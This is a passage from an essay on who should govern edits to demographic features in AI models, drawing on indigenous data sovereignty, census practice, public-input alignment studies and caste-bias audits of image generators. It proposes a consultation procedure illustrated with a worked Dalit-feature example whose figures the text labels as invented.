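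A dispute in Arizona shows why individual consent may not be enough. From 1990, members of the Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be a diabetes study. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the Havasupai's own account of their origins. The findings would have described even a member who had refused to give blood. In 2010 Arizona State University paid 41 members $700,000 and returned the samples.

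A people can exercise this control most easily over data it holds. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from its community's recordings and licenses the data on terms meant to keep the benefits with Māori. Control over data comes too late for a model that has already learned from the public web. To affect such a model, the claim would have to extend to the model's features.

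The argument for extending it has four premises:

1. The features for a group affect how a model treats and portrays its members.
2. People should control decisions whose consequences fall on them.
3. Members know the group's boundaries and customs better than outsiders do.
4. Members can reach a decision that counts as the group's own.

If all four hold, the people a feature describes should control edits to it.

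### Who is affected, and who could consent

Hu and colleagues changed models' answers about patients by reversing a few neurons, so features can affect how a model treats people. It is harder to say which people a given feature affects. The GPT-2 feature for Sri Lanka and Tamil Nadu also responds to the surname Lankford, and an SAE's "Indian" feature may leave out Tamils. A feature is not a group of people who could vote on an edit, and its label is a poor guide to whom a developer should ask.

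Individuals also cannot consent to an edit the way a patient consents to an operation. If one Tamil agrees and another refuses, a developer who changes the model's weights changes them for both. Peoples with their own governments can solve this by authorising someone to decide for them. The Navajo Nation, for example, declared a moratorium on genetic research in 2002. No comparable body represents everyone a model might describe as Black, Muslim or Dalit.

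Editing a group's feature can also affect people outside the group. In 2005 two Hindu organisations asked California to change school textbook passages about India, including some on caste. Dalit groups objected that the changes would play down caste discrimination, and the state board of education rejected several of the disputed changes. If only Brahmins could decide on a "Brahmin" feature, they could weaken its link with the exclusion of Dalits from temples. The principle that people should control decisions that affect them would give Dalits a say too.

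### What self-identification misses

Discrimination depends on how others see a person. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, cites research showing that Hispanic Americans' answers to the census race question poorly predict how other Americans would classify them by appearance. One reason is that people in the Dominican Republic use "Black" to mean Haitians. An employer who discriminates by skin colour judges applicants by appearance, so a fairness test that uses only self-reported race could miss the discrimination.

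One remedy is to ask people both how they identify and how others usually see them. Members of a group also tend to know which cues provoke bad treatment. A developer could therefore use self-identification to decide what a group is called and who belongs to it, and use names, accents or other noticeable cues to test for discrimination. The exception in General Recommendation 8 arguably allows this.

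### Who speaks for the group

Before the 2021 census in England and Wales, campaigners wanted the form to list "Sikh" as an ethnic group as well as a religion. All 112 gurdwaras (Sikh temples) that answered a survey supported the idea. But in focus groups held for the statistics office, some Sikhs, especially younger ones, objected because the form already asked about religion. The office would not have found this disagreement if it had consulted only the gurdwaras. It decided not to list "Sikh" as an ethnic group.

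Lower-status members can have different interests from those who usually speak for the group. In Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, Madigas campaigned for three decades for a separate share of the places reserved for Scheduled Castes, arguing that another Dalit caste, the Malas, received most of them. Mala organisations opposed dividing the places. In 2024, India's Supreme Court allowed states to make such divisions.

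A majority can also vote people out of the group. Some Cherokees held Black people in slavery, and an 1866 treaty gave the freed people and their descendants citizenship in the Cherokee Nation. In 2007 more than three-quarters of Cherokee voters supported an amendment that took citizenship away from most of these descendants. A federal court restored their rights ten years later. The Cherokee Nation is an elected government with a strong claim to data sovereignty, but a developer who edited a model's Cherokee category to match the 2007 vote would have helped to exclude some of the people the edit affected.

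The vote also illustrates what democratic theorists call the boundary problem. People cannot vote on who belongs to a group until someone has decided who may vote. If Muslims voted on whether a "Muslim" feature should cover Ahmadis, the result could depend on whether Ahmadis took part. Converts raise the same problem when their old and new communities disagree about where they belong.

When a category brings benefits, people also have a reason to claim it. China's censuses counted 4.3 million Manchus in 1982 and 9.8 million in 1990, far more growth than births could explain. Members of minorities had advantages in family planning and university admission, although some of the new Manchus had previously hidden their identity out of fear. Outside checks can be inconsistent. In 2007 a panel at the University of Brasília, judging applicants for the racial quota from photographs, accepted one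 identical twin as Black and rejected the other.

Individuals have little to gain from making a false claim to influence an edit to a feature. Organisations may gain more, because an edit could improve their reputation or make their version of a tradition the standard one. A developer can reduce this risk by consulting several organisations and people who belong to none, and by publishing each request and who made it.

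These difficulties rule out giving a group's leaders sole control, but they do not justify excluding its members. Members have the best claim to reject a name given to them and to point out who is missing. They should also be able to demand a test for discrimination, and their leaders should not be able to block it, since it may be dissenters' only protection.

### Public input into model principles

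AI companies have asked the public about general principles more often than about particular groups. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had 1,002 American adults propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. It did not match by race, because the survey company's tools could not do so. After removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, the researchers had 275 statements. They sorted participants into opinion groups by their votes and scored each statement by

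consensus = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

Multiplying the shares is meant to stop a majority from overriding a smaller group, because one low share pulls down the whole product. But it protects only the groups that the sorting finds, and here the sorting found two. Suppose a minority of 20 people in a sample of 1,000 all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. If the 20 are evenly divided between two opinion groups of 500, the score is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96, well above the cut-off of roughly 0.72 that Huang and colleagues used. If the 20 formed a third group, the score would be 0.

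The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The public version showed less bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, the American test of stereotypes. This may be due more to the public's emphasis on impartiality than to minority participation, since BBQ rewards a model for declining to guess. Anthropic's list had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies. The public's 75 principles had none, although the researchers had included a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives in the vote. The final list also left out a suggestion to prioritise marginalised communities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

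OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Participants ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, and their preferences matched a model's reading of OpenAI's principles about 80 percent of the time. Researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the principles, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

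Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, mainly about how good character forms. One discussion led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments. Anthropic hopes the talks will inform Claude's constitution, but the change it describes concerns Claude's general conduct, not how Claude represents any religion. Clergy may also be the wrong people to ask about dissenters from their own faith.

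### Workshops and audits on South Asian images

Research on image generators has come closer to asking people about their own categories. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants suggested prompts and discussed the images, which they said relied on stereotypes and favoured dominant cultures. The researchers did not recruit by caste or class, and they note that requiring English probably favoured upper-class city dwellers. They also chose which images to show, so they call the study "community-centered rather than participatory".

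The main 2026 study of caste in such images had no outside participants at all. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, relied partly on the experience of their own team, four of whom grew up in India or Bangladesh. They chose 16 Indian names: some associated with upper or lower castes, some with ambiguous surnames, and some with no surname. They had Google's Gemini show each name alone in six everyday settings, and each of the 120 possible pairs twice in every setting:

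6 × (16 + 2 × 120) = 1,536 images

One upper-caste name produced an image of a smiling woman in a clean street, and one lower-caste name produced an image of a street cleaner with a broom. One person without a surname appeared on the coast in front of boats and a fishing net, and another appeared making pots. Singh and colleagues conclude that caste bias does not depend on an explicit caste marker. They generated only one image for each name or pair per prompt and selected examples to interpret, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of bias can occur than of how often they occur.

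Singh and colleagues also reject the idea of a uniform lower-caste or upper-caste community. Their discussions support this, since one author explained that surnames in that author's community do not necessarily indicate caste. The researchers kept the names they used secret because publishing them could help people identify and mistreat members of lower castes.

Participants had more influence in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, by Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues. The researchers asked nine people from Tamil Nadu, eight from Kerala and ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain what makes a picture of a familiar object acceptable, then turned the answers into checklists. Participants wanted pictures of the mridangam, a South Indian drum, to show the black circle on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. A checklist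 written by GPT-4o left out the circle.

The participants disagreed about a third of the images, even though the images were of objects such as drums, boats and canes. Johnson and colleagues dropped the most disputed criteria. That works for a drum, because a picture can be good enough even if people disagree about some details, but for a contested category it would remove the question that needs an answer, such as whether a picture of Muslims at prayer may show Ahmadis.

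The checklists were also less accurate when a model applied them. A researcher from the team judged that none of 50 generated pictures of a Keralan racing boat met every criterion, but GPT-4o passed 17 percent of them. A group can therefore help write a standard and still lose control over how a company applies it.

### CIRCSheets

Mickel's CIRCSheets is a set of questions for anyone who builds a data set or model with racial categories. The questions cover the categories and the reasons for them, how people are placed in them, the society they are meant for, the treatment of people with several identities, and the developers' backgrounds. The questions in the last group also cover which community members the developers consulted.

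Mickel checked the questions with academics in Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology, then completed a sheet for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Many of the answers were "unclear" or "unknown", including the answer about who had decided each defendant's race. The sheet would help a researcher avoid treating the race labels as the defendants' own answers, though it could not fix the data.

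To show why the categories matter, Mickel trained simple classifiers on COMPAS data with different racial groups included. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4 and 68.0 percent, but the share of Hispanic reoffenders identified correctly ranged from 35.6 to 46.7 percent. These percentages are consistent with a test group of 45 people, so the difference would be about five people and could partly be chance. The example still shows that stable overall accuracy can hide changes for a small group.

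A completed sheet shows a developer's choices, but it gives the people in the categories no power to change those choices. Mickel warns that developers could treat it as another formality.

### A procedure based on census practice

Census offices have long asked people about categories that nobody can define to everyone's satisfaction. The procedure proposed below adapts some of their methods to features but is untested.

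1. **Publish the list and its purpose.** The developer names the groups and text used to find the feature, the groups used for comparison, and the tasks that the edit will affect. A CIRCSheet could hold most of this.
2. **Test the list with people it leaves out.** Interviews with a few Afro-Latinos revealed a problem that a much larger American test had not shown.
3. **Keep fine detail.** The developer records results under the names people use for themselves, with a published rule for merging them, so that others can recombine the groups. India's 2011 caste survey lacked such a rule.
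4. **Allow objections.** Anyone whom the edit affects can object anonymously, inside or outside the group, and receives a written answer. A serious objection suspends the edit until the developer has tested the problem.
5. **Set a revision date.** The edit lapses on that date unless the developer repeats the tests and renews it.

This procedure helps most with two of the four tests of authority, knowledge and appeal. It helps less with mandate, because nobody elects the participants. Accountability would still require a regulator who could penalise a developer for ignoring the answers.

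### Editing a caste feature

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit" and overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin" when asked who is clever. Suppose a developer finds that a feature in a similar model is active on "Dalit" and makes words for sewage and cleaning more likely. The developer wants to weaken this link.

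The published purpose would have to be narrow. According to a news headline cited by Singh and colleagues, 77 percent of India's manual scavengers, who clean latrines and sewers by hand, are Dalits. A labour lawyer needs a model that can provide this information. The developer could therefore apply the edit when the model invents characters or assesses applicants, and switch it off for questions about caste and work. The notice would list the castes used to find the feature, but only auditors would see the surnames, because publishing them would carry the danger that led Singh and colleagues to withhold theirs.

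Next, the developer would recruit people the list omits. A list based on the legal Scheduled Castes, for instance, would exclude Dalit Christians and Muslims. The developer should also include sanitation workers, and pay people to take part in their own languages, so that English speakers from Dalit organisations are not the only participants.

The invented figures below show why the results need fine detail. They give the share of stories in which the model makes a character a cleaner, with equal numbers of stories for each group:

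| Group | Before the edit | After |
|---|---|---|
| Balmiki | 40% | 10% |
| Mahar | 20% | 8% |
| Madiga | 30% | 18% |
| Average of these three Scheduled Castes | 30% | 12% |
| Dalit Christians | 14% | 20% |
| Average of all four groups | 26% | 14% |

The edit seems to work for the Scheduled Castes, and it still seems to work when Dalit Christians are included in the average. Only the separate row for Dalit Christians shows that the edit made the model's treatment of them worse. The breakdown by group also lets Madigas see that they gained less than Balmikis, which an organisation speaking for all Dalits might not think to check.

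Some objections would probably concern Brahmins, because the edit leaves "clever" attached to them. Singh and colleagues criticise research that treats upper castes as a neutral baseline. They also found that some models would draw a person from the Balmiki caste only after adding words such as "dignified", as if dignity could be assumed only for upper-caste people. The developer could respond by testing how often Brahmins appear as cleaners and Dalits as professors, and by editing both links. A sanitation workers' union might object that the edited model now avoids their work altogether, which would require a narrower edit.

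The first revision could reasonably come after a year. A later revision could use the caste names people give in Census 2027, once officials publish them. The developer should also start again whenever it retrains the model or the SAE, because the new feature may cover different people even if its label is still "Dalit".
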